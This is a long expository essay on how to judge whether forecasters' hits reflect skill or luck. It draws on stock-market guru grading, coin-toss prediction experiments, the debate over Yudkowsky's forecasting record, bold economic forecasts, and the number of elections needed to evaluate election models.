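Testing forecasters' reasons helps only if skilled forecasters pass more often than unskilled ones. Suppose 80% of skilled forecasters and 20% of unskilled ones give convincing reasons. Of the 65 people who were right, 16 skilled and 9 unskilled ones remain, and the chance that a remaining forecaster is skilled rises from 31% to 64%. If 60% of the unskilled can also give convincing reasons, 16 skilled and 27 unskilled people remain, and the chance is 37%. If the test were so strict that only a tenth of each group could pass, six or seven people would remain but the chance would still be 31%, so having few people left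 doesn't show that the test worked.

Nobody has measured these pass rates for most subjects, and a persuasive writer can be a poor forecaster. Also, once the listener knows what happened, she knows which considerations mattered, so an argument that mentioned them looks wiser than it did when it was written. She could guard against this by judging many forecasters' arguments before learning who was right, but people usually look up a forecaster's reasoning because the forecast came true.

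### Sixty-eight market forecasters

We can't tell how much of a set of forecasting records is luck without the misses as well as the hits. Steve LeCompte, founder of the research firm CXO Advisory, collected both for forecasters of the American stock market. The firm's final report, *Guru Grades*, covers 6,582 public forecasts by 68 experts. LeCompte collected them from 2005 to 2012, and the oldest dates from 1998. He looked for dated archives that nobody had edited to remove mistakes, and he turned away some experts who volunteered without such an archive.

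He compared each forecast with how the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, performed over the same period. Because shares usually rise, he checked whether the index did better or worse than normal. He counted an optimistic six-month forecast as wrong if the index rose only 1%, since 4% is normal for half a year. He left out forecasts that were too vague to grade.

The forecasts were right 47% of the time. David Nassar had the highest score, 68%, and Robert Prechter had the lowest, 21%. According to Kiplinger's *Which Market Gurus Get It Right the Most?*, Nassar's score is based on 44 forecasts he made over 18 months while writing a column for a financial website.

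Selection may affect even this study. CXO Advisory warns that the media may start quoting an expert after a dramatic success and stop after a series of failures. The proportion of correct forecasts in the sample fell from 50.0% at the end of 2002 to 45.5% at the end of 2006. The firm suggests that experts may have attracted attention, or gained the confidence to publish, after a lucky run that then ended. It also suggests that the grading may have become slightly stricter.

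#### Is the spread wider than luck would produce?

The 68 experts would have had different scores even if they had all been guessing. Their average score was 47.4%. If every forecast had been an independent guess with that chance of being right, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points between their scores, based on how many forecasts each person made. The actual standard deviation is about 10 points. Eight experts scored 60% or better, compared with the two or three expected from luck.

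The forecasters' scores in the same set of forecasts look too widely spread for independent guesses. Ken Fisher was right in 66% of 120 forecasts, about four standard deviations above the average for a guesser with that many forecasts. Robert McHugh was right in 29% of 132, about as far below it. Swedroe concludes that skill is very difficult to detect because the scores form a bell curve, as random processes would. But differences in ability can produce a bell curve too, so the width of the curve is a better test.

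The forecasts were not independent, though. Someone who writes every week about the next six months covers nearly the same stretch of the market each time, so 20 columns may contain only a few separate forecasts. CXO Advisory lists this overlap among the weaknesses of its method. If the overlap cut the number of independent forecasts to a little under half, luck alone would produce a spread of 10 points. Nobody has worked out how many independent forecasts each expert made.

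Persistent optimism or pessimism can also widen the spread in experts' accuracy. An optimist does well when the market is rising, whatever her ability to time it, and the experts' records covered different years. By December 2026, CXO Advisory's *Evidence-based investing research* (2026) had graded 1,222 newer forecasts, made since 2022 by a group of 42 experts, and 42% were right. Someone who had said "stocks will go higher" on the same dates would have been right 62% of the time. The experts' pessimistic forecasts were right only 23% of the time.

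Of the 21 experts with at least 20 graded forecasts, eight also had grades in the old study. Four were optimistic in fewer than 15% of their recent forecasts, and they scored between 14% and 29%. The other four scored between 41% and 50%. Those differences are probably too large and consistent to be luck, but they mostly show who was pessimistic while the market rose. Only one of the 21, Ed Yardeni, beat the constant optimist, getting 71% of his 51 forecasts right, and the best of 21 people could easily be that far ahead by chance.

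#### Should a bold long-range forecast count for more?

In *Do Financial Gurus Produce Reliable Forecasts?*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues objected that the original study gave every forecast equal weight. They regraded almost the same collection, giving forecasts for the next month a weight of 0.25, forecasts for more than nine months ahead a weight of 1, and those in between one of two intermediate weights. They also halved the weight of unspecific forecasts, such as "the market will be volatile in the next few days". A forecaster's score was the total weight of their correct forecasts divided by the total weight of all their forecasts. The team tuned a program on 14 forecasters they had graded by hand, then used it to assign the weights by looking for keywords such as "soon".

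The new scores run from 17% to 79%, and commentators often quote this range as if it came from the original study. The lowest score, Prechter's, is based on only 24 forecasts, and the highest, John Buckingham's, on only 17. Buckingham's score rose from 59% to 79% because more of his correct forecasts were long-range and specific. James Oberweis fell from fifth place to eighteenth.

Giving specific forecasts more weight is reasonable, but unequal weights increase the effect of luck on scores. Two-thirds of the forecasts had the lowest weight for their time frame, so a few heavily weighted ones can decide a score. With the mix of weights that Bailey and colleagues report, 100 forecasts carry about as much information as 68 equally weighted ones, which would widen the spread from luck by about a fifth. Some of the extra range in the new scores is therefore due to luck.

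They also complained that the original study ignored how many forecasts each person made. Their remedy is to divide a forecaster's accuracy by the number of forecasts. This rewards people for making few forecasts, but someone with 17 forecasts needs a larger discount for luck than someone with 352. Overall, they still think some forecasters did very well, while most did not do significantly better or worse than chance.

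### Paying for coin-toss predictions

People who see a lucky run often act on it, even when they have good reason to think it is luck. Powdthavee and Riyanto (2014), in *Would you pay for transparently useless advice?*, tested this on 378 students in Thailand and Singapore with a version of the letter swindle. They credit the method to the magician Derren Brown, who used it on British television in 2008 to give one person a run of winning horse-racing tips.

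The students bet tokens on five tosses of a coin. They supplied the coins, and a different volunteer made each toss in front of everyone. Each desk had five sealed envelopes, one per toss, with a prediction inside. A student could pay 10 tokens to open an envelope before betting, or wait and open it for free after the toss. The researchers did not say who had made the predictions or how. They had distributed them so that about half of the students would get a correct one in the first round, half of those another in the second, and so on. After four tosses, 23 students had seen only correct predictions.

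Of the 378 students, 323 did not pay for the first prediction. Among those who then saw it come true, about 9% paid for the second. The share rose with each further correct prediction, and 43% of those who had seen four correct predictions paid for the fifth. Only 1% to 4% of students who had seen both right and wrong predictions paid. Most buyers bet on the predicted outcome, and buyers placed larger bets than other students in the last three rounds. Students who did better on a test of probability were about as likely to buy predictions as the rest.

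The 43% were at most ten people, and some of them may have had a defensible reason to buy a prediction. A student might suspect that the experimenters had some trick for knowing the result, and four correct predictions are 16 times more probable if they did. Correct bets paid double, so for someone planning to bet 100 tokens, a 10-token prediction was worth buying if the chance of a working trick was at least 10%. Four successes would raise a student's estimate of that chance from 1 in 145 to 10%. Buying after a single success is harder to justify, because the student's starting estimate would have to be more than 5%.

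Powdthavee and Riyanto raised this possibility themselves and asked the students in Singapore for their reasons. Those who had seen four correct predictions mostly said the predictions had been accurate so far, and did not mention a trick.

The students had seen only their own envelopes, like the readers of the swindler's letters. Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang (2024) repeated the experiment with 750 participants in *When Transparency Fails* and told some of them how the predictions were produced. These participants were significantly less willing to pay for a prediction after a run of correct ones. The explanation had less effect when participants paid by donating to charity, perhaps because they felt that a good deed might keep the run going.

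People who know which way a piece of evidence points may still not know how much it should change their minds. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, predicted that such people will overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. They found that pattern in abstract experiments, a more natural experiment, sports betting markets and financial markets. They did not study how people judge forecasters, but a single hit is weak evidence, and a hit from someone who has kept quiet about 19 other attempts is weaker still. If the pattern holds for forecasters, people will overreact most to the hits that deserve the least attention, and give too little credit to someone with a long, complete and excellent record.

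### Records that nobody has scored

Some forecasters claim to have been right but have no list of forecasts that others can check. A 2022 essay, *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, begins with an imaginary financial pundit who keeps warning that a recession may be coming but that nobody can know when. Whenever the market falls, the pundit takes credit. Since the warnings have no deadline, none of them can be proved wrong.

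According to the essay, anyone who seeks credit as a forecaster should put forecasts on record beforehand, with probabilities, and word them clearly enough that people will agree whether the event happened. There must also be enough forecasts to rule out a fluke or cherry-picking.

The essay criticized Eliezer Yudkowsky. In April 2022, forecasters on Metaculus had moved their predicted date for a weak form of artificial general intelligence about five years earlier. Yudkowsky wrote that being a slightly better reasoner meant watching others slowly update in "excruciatingly predictable directions". He had not entered his own forecasts on the site. He had also claimed to have done better than the economist Robin Hanson in their 2008 debate about whether an AI could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world.

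Yudkowsky replied that he had made a successful prediction. In April he had asked what the Metaculus forecast would look like in three years, implying that it would move again, and a month later it moved by a similar amount. One reader answered that most Metaculus users would have predicted another five-year shift within three years, and put the chance of one in the next three years at 80%. If Yudkowsky had meant 95%, a shift would favor his forecast over the reader's by a Bayes factor of 1.19, or about a quarter of a bit. Another reader pointed out that if the forecast hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question.

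Other readers defended Yudkowsky by pointing out that he had never claimed a great forecasting record, only that one Metaculus estimate was wrong, and the essay's author changed "claimed" to "implied" in response. Another said that his median date for such AI had been well before 2050, and that the Metaculus estimate had later moved towards it from a date after 2050. This reader treated that as real evidence but, because Yudkowsky had never published a full set of probabilities, changed their view only slightly, which seems about right.

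A weaker defence was that Yudkowsky had bought shares on 23 March 2020, the day the American market hit its low for the year. Many thousands of people bought shares that day, so a reader would need to know what other market calls he had made to judge whether this one was lucky.

The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson shows how much a record depends on who compiles it, since admirers of either man could draw up an impressive list of hits from it. One reader recalled that Hanson had expected AI systems using Cyc, a large hand-built database of common knowledge, to arrive well before systems that could learn from ordinary writing. Language models proved him wrong. Paul Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky came out ahead on how soon AI would matter, but thought Hanson looked better on other points. Yudkowsky had imagined a small team pulling far ahead of everyone, but by 2022 AI projects cost billions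 and several laboratories were using similar methods.

Critics can select cases too. In June 2022 the researcher Ben Garfinkel published *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, which used a set of old examples to argue that Yudkowsky's record was worse than many people believed. Garfinkel later acknowledged that the essay didn't explain how he had found the examples, which readers needed to know to judge how much they proved. He had been reading old papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the field, and had come away with a poor impression of Yudkowsky's record. Reading this way is less selective than looking for mistakes, but the examples are still the ones that struck him.

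A later reviewer of *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* agreed that almost none of people's confidence in predictions is based on calibration data, but thought the essay focused too much on Yudkowsky. Few people in his circle had a substantial forecasting record either, though the reviewer thought they were still doing much better than most.

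## Can a spectacular hit be a bad sign?

The examples so far assumed that skilled forecasters are more likely than unskilled ones to call a rare event, so a hit always raised a listener's trust. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) questions that assumption for *extreme calls*, meaning forecasts far from what most forecasters expect. If poor forecasters make extreme calls more often than good ones do, they will also make more of the extreme calls that come true. The Bayes factor for a correct extreme call then falls below 1, so the hit should lower the listener's trust.

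### How over-reacting produces hits

A simple version of the argument has two forecasters, who both predict how far a quantity such as inflation will end up from its usual level. Call the usual level 0, and suppose outcomes follow a bell curve with variance 1, so that about two-thirds lie between −1 and 1 and only 2.3% lie above 2. Before predicting, each forecaster sees only a signal, which is the outcome plus random noise that also has variance 1.

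If the signal is 3, the outcome might be 3 with no noise, or 1 with noise of 2. Large outcomes are as rare as large amounts of noise, so the best guess is that each contributed half of the signal, which gives a forecast of 1.5. A careful forecaster halves every signal, while an over-reactor forecasts the signal itself, 3.

The over-reactor's error equals the noise, so her mean squared error is 1.0. The careful forecaster's error is half the difference between the noise and the outcome, which gives a mean squared error of 0.5. Someone who ignored the signal and forecast 0 every time would also have a mean squared error of 1.0, so by this measure the signal doesn't make the over-reactor any more accurate.

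But the over-reactor forecasts a value above 2 about 34 times as often as the careful forecaster. She does so whenever the signal is above 2, which happens 7.9% of the time, while the careful forecaster does so only when the signal is above 4, which happens 0.23% of the time. If the outcome is 2.5, the over-reactor will have forecast a value above 2 unless the noise was below −0.5, so the probability that she did is 0.69. The careful forecaster needed noise above 1.5, which has a probability of 0.07. If the two types are equally common, learning that someone forecast a value above 2 before this outcome lowers the chance that the person is careful from 50% to 9%.

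The over-reactor's information is as good as the careful forecaster's. A listener who knew how much she overreacts could halve all her forecasts to get the careful forecaster's.

The careful forecaster also knows more about extreme outcomes than she conveys in her forecasts. When the signal is 3, she forecasts 1.5, but she puts the chance of an outcome above 2 at 24%, ten times the base rate. If the outcome is 2.5, she seems to have missed it, because she gave a single number instead of a probability.

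### When a hit is a good sign

The result reverses if forecasters differ in the quality of their information rather than in how strongly they react to it. Suppose a third forecaster's noise has a variance of only 0.25. Her best forecast is 0.8 times the signal, because most of the variation in her signal is real. Her mean squared error is 0.2, and she calls an outcome of 2.5 with probability 0.50. She is 7.5 times as likely to make this hit as the careful forecaster with ordinary information, so it should raise a listener's trust.

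This is what the three would do over 10,000 forecasts, in which the outcome would be above 2 about 228 times.

| | Over-reactor | Careful, ordinary information | Careful, better information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Forecasts above 2 | 786 | 23 | 127 |
| Of these, outcome really above 2 | 145 (18%) | 14 (61%) | 91 (72%) |
| Chance of having called an outcome of 2.5 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.50 |

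Any real group probably contains all three types. Suppose that out of 100 forecasters, 80 are careful with ordinary information, 10 have better information and 10 over-react. When the outcome is 2.5, about five of the careful forecasters, five of the better informed and seven of the over-reactors will have predicted it. A correct prediction therefore raises the chance that a forecaster is better informed from 10% to 29%, and the chance that she over-reacts from 10% to 40%. The listener should expect slightly worse forecasts from her than from a forecaster picked at random, with a mean squared error of 0.61 instead of 0.52.

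A forecaster's other forecasts can help to show whether she over-reacts to her information or is careful with it. Over-reactors forecast values above 2 more than three times as often as such values occur, while careful forecasters forecast them less often than they occur, even if their information is excellent. A listener can count someone's extreme forecasts without waiting for the outcomes.

### Laboratory experiments and economists

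Whether a hit is a bad sign in practice depends on how forecasters differ. Denrell and Fang tested this in two laboratory experiments and found results consistent with their model. According to a summary printed with Denrell (2013), the Harvard Business Review interview *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, people whose wild bets succeeded were on average the worst predictors, although others remembered them for their hits. Denrell added that personality seemed to drive the wild predictions. This supports the over-reaction explanation, but professionals might have private information that justifies a bold forecast, which people in a laboratory rarely have.

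Denrell and Fang also studied professionals, using the Wall Street Journal's Survey of Economic Forecasts, which every six months asked about 50 economists to predict figures such as unemployment, inflation and gross national product. According to Keohane's *That guy who called the big one?* (2011), they used the seven surveys from July 2002 to July 2005. They defined an outcome as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the economists' average prediction, and a forecast as extreme by the same rule. For each economist, they calculated how often she had made an extreme forecast when the outcome was extreme, and compared this with her average error over all her forecasts.

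Economists who correctly predicted more of the extreme outcomes had larger average errors, with a correlation of 0.53. The economist with the most correct extreme predictions, six, missed the actual figures by 41.5% on average, while the others missed by 17.4%. That comparison involves a single person, so the correlation is a better guide to the size of the effect. The number of correct extreme predictions accounts for a little over a quarter of the variation in average error, so there can be many exceptions.

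Denrell's favorite example is the economist Sung Won Sohn, who came first in the survey for 2005. A Californian jeans maker had told him that it couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, so he guessed that people had money to spend and raised his forecasts for growth and inflation. Most of the other forecasters expected inflation to fall. In the two previous periods he had come 43rd and 49th out of 55.

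Those two rankings are weak evidence by themselves. Someone ranked at random would come 43rd or lower about a quarter of the time, and would do so twice in a row about once in 18 tries. Sohn did well again almost twenty years after his first success, when The Wall Street Journal congratulated him and four others on their forecasts of January 2024. But someone ranked at random among 55 people would reach the top five once in 11 tries, so the second success doesn't show much either.

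### Does the survey prove it?

A reviewer on Daily Speculations, an investment website, complained that three years of data were too few and asked why Denrell and Fang had not used more recent figures. The shortage is worse than the number of forecasts suggests, because economists tend to be wrong together. *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (Mitchell and Pearce, 2004) examined the same newspaper's panel from 1982 to 2002. In about half of the surveys, nearly all the economists missed the short-term interest rate in the same direction, and this was even more common for the long-term rate and the dollar's value in yen. Seven surveys therefore contain only a few separate surprises, and someone who happened to guess the right direction on two or three of them could score several extreme hits.

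The reviewer also objected to the measure, which he had not seen before despite long experience in forecasting research. He argued that people who often make forecasts far from the average will naturally have larger errors, so the measure itself produces part of the 0.53 correlation.

This criticism of the number is fair, but it is weaker against the argument, which is only that people who make many extreme forecasts are usually wrong. Making more extreme forecasts also doesn't automatically lead to larger errors. The well-informed forecaster in the table predicts extreme outcomes far more often than her ordinary colleague and has smaller errors. If many economists had been like her, the correlation would have been negative.

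A bigger weakness is that the threshold for "extreme" was mild. If the average forecast for inflation was 2%, anything above 2.4% or below 1.6% counted. In 2003, when American short-term interest rates were around 1%, a difference of 0.2 percentage points was enough. The results may not apply to people who foresee a financial crisis or a new technology.

The bold economists did not necessarily have poor judgment. Denrell said that he and Fang chose this survey because its forecasters, unlike television pundits, had no incentive to make optimistic predictions. But the newspaper prints each economist's name and employer, and Mitchell and Pearce found that independent forecasters made more radical predictions than those at financial institutions. They take this as evidence that some economists exaggerate on purpose, since a consultant gains more publicity from being right when everyone else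 is wrong. A consultant could do this while privately holding sensible views. The listener hears only the published forecast, so it makes little difference to her whether the forecaster is exaggerating or has poor judgment.

Most of the panel also predicted interest and exchange rates less accurately than a rule that assumes no change. In a field like that, hardly anyone can have much better information than the rest, so a bold forecast is likely to come from over-reaction or showmanship. The result could easily be different in a field where a few people know much more than others. A virologist who predicts an epidemic before her colleagues may have seen samples that they haven't.

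Denrell went further than his evidence when he said that successful bold predictions don't signal competence "at all", and that even two are more likely to be a fluke. In the model, a hit can be evidence for or against competence, depending on the mix of forecasters. He also distinguished boldness from accuracy. Nate Silver correctly predicted the result in all 50 states in the 2012 US presidential election. Denrell pointed out that many others were saying the same thing and Silver was just more precise, but thought Silver seemed a good predictor.

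### What if one warning is worth many false alarms?

Average error may be the wrong measure if one hit can make up for many misses. The host of Freakonomics, a radio programme that interviewed Fang, suggested that bold forecasters might be like baseball's home-run hitters, who often strike out but score heavily when they connect. Denrell's interviewer made a similar point about the stock market, where one hit can bring huge gains. Denrell agreed, but said that people who relied heavily on the forecaster with the hit probably wouldn't come out ahead. His survey data can't settle this because they measure errors, not profits.

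The over-reactor in the table catches 145 of the 228 extreme outcomes, while the careful forecaster with the same information catches 14. The over-reactor also raises about 630 more false alarms, roughly five for each additional success. The over-reactor's warnings are worth having if preparing for a disaster that doesn't come costs much less than a fifth of what preparation saves when it does. Earthquake drills and pandemic stockpiles might meet that test.

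But the listener doesn't need an over-reactor to get these warnings. The careful forecaster predicts a value above 1 exactly when the over-reactor predicts one above 2, because both do so when the signal is above 2. So a listener who wants more warnings can act whenever the careful forecaster predicts a value above 1, and get the same 145 successes and the same false alarms. She also gets accurate forecasts on ordinary days, and can change how cautious she is when the consequences change. Better still, she can ask for a probability and act whenever it is high enough to make acting worthwhile.

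The case for bold forecasters is stronger if nobody careful is making public forecasts, or if careful people keep quiet about a 24% chance of disaster for fear of embarrassment, because the choice is then between an unreliable warning and no warning.

#### Grading only after disasters

The public often looks at forecasts only after a catastrophe, and asks who saw it coming. This causes a problem usually called the forecaster's dilemma. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy under such grading. Suppose a crisis happens in 5% of years. If listeners compute Brier scores only for crisis years, an alarmist who says 100% every year gets a perfect 0, and an honest forecaster who says 5% gets 0.90. Over all years, the alarmist averages 0.95 and the honest forecaster 0.05.

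The economist Steven Levitt told Freakonomics that his mother, a self-proclaimed psychic, predicted a stock market crash every year and had been right twice in 15 years. She talked a lot about those two, and he had to remind her of the other 13. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that forecasters who know that people will judge them only after extreme events have an incentive to exaggerate the probability of such events, even if this makes their forecasts less calibrated. A listener can avoid being misled by looking at every year in which the forecaster predicted a crisis and checking how often one came.

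### Crisis callers after the crisis

In 2006 the economist Nouriel Roubini told an audience at the International Monetary Fund that the United States was heading for a housing bust, an oil shock and a deep recession. Many listeners thought he was a crank, but the financial crisis made him famous. Keohane followed his later predictions. In October 2008 Roubini expected hundreds of hedge funds to fail and said the government would have to close the markets for a week or two, which did not happen. In January 2009 he predicted that oil would stay below $40 all year, but it finished just under $80. In March 2009 he predicted that the S&P 500 would fall below 600 that year, but it ended the year above 1,115, up 23.5%.

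These misses are what we would expect from an over-reactor, but they are closer to one mistake than to three, because Roubini made them all within six months and they all assumed that the crisis would keep getting worse. Keohane also picked them for an article about bad forecasters, just as Roubini's admirers pick his 2006 talk. Still, the misses show that foreseeing the start of a crisis didn't enable him to foresee its end.

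The fund manager Michael Burry, who also foresaw the housing crash, has since posted occasional cryptic warnings about shares. The Dangerous Economist (2025), a blog, quotes a Wall Street Journal column in which Spencer Jakab checked five of them, beginning in 2019. Someone who bought an S&P 500 fund on each date would have gained an average of roughly 16% over the next six months, or 34% annualized. Burry's warnings were often vague about timing, so Jakab chose the six-month limit, and a longer one might make Burry's record look better or worse. Jakab also recalls Elaine Garzarelli, who warned of the 1987 crash on television shortly before it happened. She was for a while the best-paid strategist on Wall Street, but the mutual funds she later ran performed poorly.

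Ken Fisher is a possible counterexample. Kiplinger reports that he correctly told investors to avoid shares during the worst of the 2000–02 fall, and he came third among the 68 market forecasters graded by CXO Advisory. His graded record includes that call, though, so the two facts aren't independent.

A hit may also make the forecaster worse. *Does Past Success Lead Analysts to Become Overconfident?* found that analysts who had beaten the median analyst's earnings predictions over the previous four quarters tended to be less accurate with their next prediction and further from the consensus. Luck running out could explain the loss of accuracy, but not the move away from the consensus. The study's explanation is that the analysts credited a short-lived success to their own ability and became overconfident. Fame could make someone like Roubini overconfident too, and would give him many more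 occasions to make predictions.

### One-hit wonders

Denrell has since studied how success can change the odds of succeeding again. In *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders*, Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2022) model people of high and low ability who each make two attempts. On the first, high-ability people succeed 60% of the time and low-ability people 40%. Success brings money and contacts, which in one version mostly help high-ability people. Their chance of succeeding on the second attempt rises to 90%, while that of low-ability people rises to 50%. After a failure, the chances drop to 15% and 5%.

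If the two types are equally common, someone who succeeds and then fails has a 23% chance of being able, compared with 37% for someone who fails twice. The person with one success looks worse because able people rarely fail with so many advantages, while almost everyone fails without them.

With other numbers, a failure followed by a success can be better evidence of ability than two successes. Suppose a first success raises the chance of succeeding next time to 70% for able people and 59.5% for people without ability, while a first failure lowers it to 50% and 5%. Someone who fails and then succeeds has an 87% chance of being able, compared with 64% for someone who succeeds twice. After a success, people without ability succeed again almost as often as able people, but they rarely recover from a failure.

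Denrell and colleagues found results consistent with this second pattern in two sets of data. Canadian ice hockey players who reached the National Hockey League scored more points and earned more if the country's junior league had not initially selected them. In an experiment with music downloads, songs that started out unpopular were better than initially popular songs that ended with the same market share. Neither result involves forecasters or tests the claim about one-hit wonders.

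Both reversals require past results to affect the chance of success more than ability does. That may be true of venture capital, where one famous investment attracts better start-ups to a fund. It is doubtful for forecasting, because calling one recession doesn't make the next one easier to predict. If an able forecaster's chance of success stays at 60% and a poor one's at 40%, a hit followed by a miss leaves a 50% chance that the forecaster is able, and two misses leave 31%. A hit followed by a miss would look worse than two misses only if fame from the hit had given the forecaster something that helps able forecasters much more than poor ones, such as private briefings from central bankers.

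## How many resolved questions does it take to tell skill from luck?

A listener who doesn't want to rely on one correct prediction can ask for a longer record. The length needed depends on how much evidence each resolved question adds, which is very little when two forecasters give similar numbers.

Suppose every event in a series has a true probability of 80%. One forecaster says 80% each time and her rival says 70%. When an event happens, the Bayes factor in her favor is 80 ÷ 70, or 0.193 bits. When it doesn't, the factor is 20 ÷ 30, so she loses 0.585 bits. On average she gains 0.8 × 0.193 − 0.2 × 0.585, or 0.037 bits per question. Odds of 32 to 1 are five bits, so she needs about 135 independent questions to reach them.

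Odds of 32 to 1 would raise a listener's confidence in her from 50% to 97%, or from 10% to 78%. Reaching those odds takes 135 questions on average, but there is about an 8% chance that her rival would still be ahead at that point because a few more events than usual had failed to happen.

| Rival says (truth is 80%) | Average gain per question | Questions needed for 32 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.278 bits | 18 |
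| 60% | 0.132 bits | 38 |
| 70% | 0.037 bits | 135 |
| 75% | 0.010 bits | 495 |

Halving the gap between the two forecasts nearly quadruples the number of questions needed to tell skill from luck. A forecaster who is much better than her rivals can show it within a few dozen questions, while one who is slightly better may need hundreds.

Yudkowsky could expect only about 0.05 bits of evidence in his favor from his Olympiad bet with Christiano, even if his own probability was correct. He would need about 100 such bets on unrelated events to expect 5 bits, which is a likelihood ratio of 32 to 1.

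### One election every four years

American presidential elections are a hard case because forecasters make very confident claims about them and the results arrive slowly. In the August 2024 preprint *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood calculated how many elections it would take for a skilled forecaster to be 95% likely to have called more winners than a pundit who flips a coin.

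Their assumptions make each election as informative as possible. The forecaster has the same chance of being right every time, the pundit's guesses are independent of hers, and the elections are independent of one another. Suppose the forecaster is right 75% of the time, which matches the record of the website FiveThirtyEight over four elections, and the pundit is right half the time. After one election, she is ahead with probability 0.75 × 0.5, or 37.5%, and behind with probability 0.25 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Otherwise they are level. After four elections, her chance of being ahead is still only 66%.

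| Forecaster's accuracy | Elections until she is 95% likely to be ahead | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

Telling two good forecasters apart takes far longer. Grimmer and colleagues imagined a world in which the favorite has an 89% chance of winning every election, the same chance FiveThirtyEight's final forecast gave Joe Biden in 2020. A forecaster who always says 89% needs seven elections to be 95% likely to have a better Brier score than someone who always says 50%, and 25 elections against someone who always says 70%. Against someone who always says 85%, she needs 647 elections, or 2,588 years. She has the better score only if the favorite has won more than 87% of the time, the midpoint of the two forecasts, and it takes hundreds of elections before the favorite's share of wins is reliably above that.

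Grimmer and colleagues report identical results for the average absolute error, the gap between forecast and outcome without squaring. That can't be right, because by absolute error 89% beats 85% whenever the favorite has won more than half the elections, so the better forecaster would have a 97% chance of leading after only three. A forecast of 100% would also score better than either of them, so absolute error doesn't reward honest forecasts and isn't much use here.

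### Why 50 states are not 50 tests

Each presidential election also produces 50 state results, plus one for the District of Columbia. The forecaster's successes in different states tend to occur together, so these results are weaker evidence of her skill than the same number of independent tests would be. If polls underestimate a party's support in Wisconsin, they probably underestimate it in Michigan too.

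The size of this effect follows from the variance of an average. Score each state 1 if the forecaster called it correctly and 0 if she didn't. Suppose each score has variance σ², and any two states' scores have correlation ρ. The variance of the total is the sum of all the variances and covariances. With N states there are N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by N² turns the total into an average:

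variance of her success rate = σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) ÷ N

With M independent states, the variance would be σ² ÷ M. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent questions that would be as informative as the N correlated ones:

effective number of questions = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between successes | 10 questions | 50 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
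| 0.01 | 9.2 | 34 | 83 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The effective number of questions can't exceed 1 ÷ ρ, however many there are. Grimmer and colleagues give the variance for N states in each of T elections as σ²(1 − ρ) ÷ (NT) + σ²ρ ÷ T. Counting more states, or splitting them into counties, shrinks only the first term, so shrinking the second requires more elections.

The formula overstates the evidence from state results because it treats every state as equally hard to call. Most are easy, and a correct call in Wyoming is almost no evidence of skill. Nate Silver called all 50 states correctly in 2012. Suppose that nine were in real doubt and that he had a 75% chance of getting each one right. If those nine calls had been independent, he would have had about a 1 in 13 chance of getting them all right. If they had all depended on a single question, such as whether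 the polls were sound that year, his chance would have been 3 in 4.

A forecaster can also predict the average state better than a rival but do worse at predicting who becomes president, because the Electoral College weights states by size.

Grimmer and colleagues tested how much state results help by simulating 4,000 years of elections. They treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth and simulated all the states together, preserving the model's correlations between them. They then measured how many elections it would take to distinguish that model from four weaker rivals. Using the average absolute error in electoral votes, it took 653 elections to distinguish it from a forecast called The Cycle, and more than 1,000 to distinguish it from The Economist's. Using Brier scores on the states, it took 17 and 21. State results therefore help a lot if people score the probabilities, but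 distinguishing these forecasts still takes 68 to 84 years. Real elections would take longer, because the simulation assumes that politics and polling don't change.

Forecasters also have to estimate these correlations for their own models. *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024) describes how The Economist's team revised its 2020 model to estimate more carefully how polling errors in different states are correlated. The team checked the result against only three elections, those of 2012, 2016 and 2020.

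### Vote margins, and judging the method

The statistician Andrew Gelman, a member of that team, replied to Grimmer and colleagues in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*. He accepted that the sample is small but thought "decades to millennia" an overstatement, because forecasters predict the margin of victory as well as the winner. Models based on the economy and on which party held office correctly predicted every election from 1984 to 1996, none of which was a toss-up. A coin flip would have given the loser of the 1984 landslide an even chance, but a comparison that counts only winners gives forecasters no extra credit for knowing he was unlikely to win.

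A rough calculation supports him. Suppose the winner's lead, counted as positive for one party and negative for the other, varies between elections with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and a forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 3 points. If leads and errors both follow bell curves, each result gives her an average of log₂(8 ÷ 3), or 1.4 bits, over someone who knows only the usual spread. She would reach 32 to 1 in about four elections. Predicting only the winner can never give her more than one bit per election over a coin-flipper, and in a close race it gives much less.

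The advantage shrinks when elections are close. If leads vary by only 4 points, each result provides 0.4 bits and she needs 12 elections. Gelman similarly noted that the coin-flip comparison relies heavily on recent elections having been nearly tied.

Grimmer and colleagues answered him with the example of Steven Rosenstone, a political scientist who published a forecasting model in 1983. If Rosenstone's method picked the winner 85% of the time and he had started forecasting in 1980, it would take until 2028 to distinguish him from a coin-flipper. A better-informed pundit would be even harder to beat. Gelman agreed about the pundit, who could match a forecast by repeating it, but said that the 85% figure left out the information that made Rosenstone's model good.

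G. Elliott Morris of FiveThirtyEight proposed a harder test than beating a coin flip, which was to beat a pundit who expects each state to vote as it did last time. He also pointed out that errors in polls carry over into the forecasts that use them. There have been many more polls than elections, so it should be easier to tell whether pollsters beat guesswork. The economist Rajiv Sethi suggested using betting markets to test forecasts. He and his colleagues had turned forecasting models into virtual traders, each with a budget, and measured their profits on state and congressional races. He suspected that a trader that treated every race as a coin flip would lose a lot of money.

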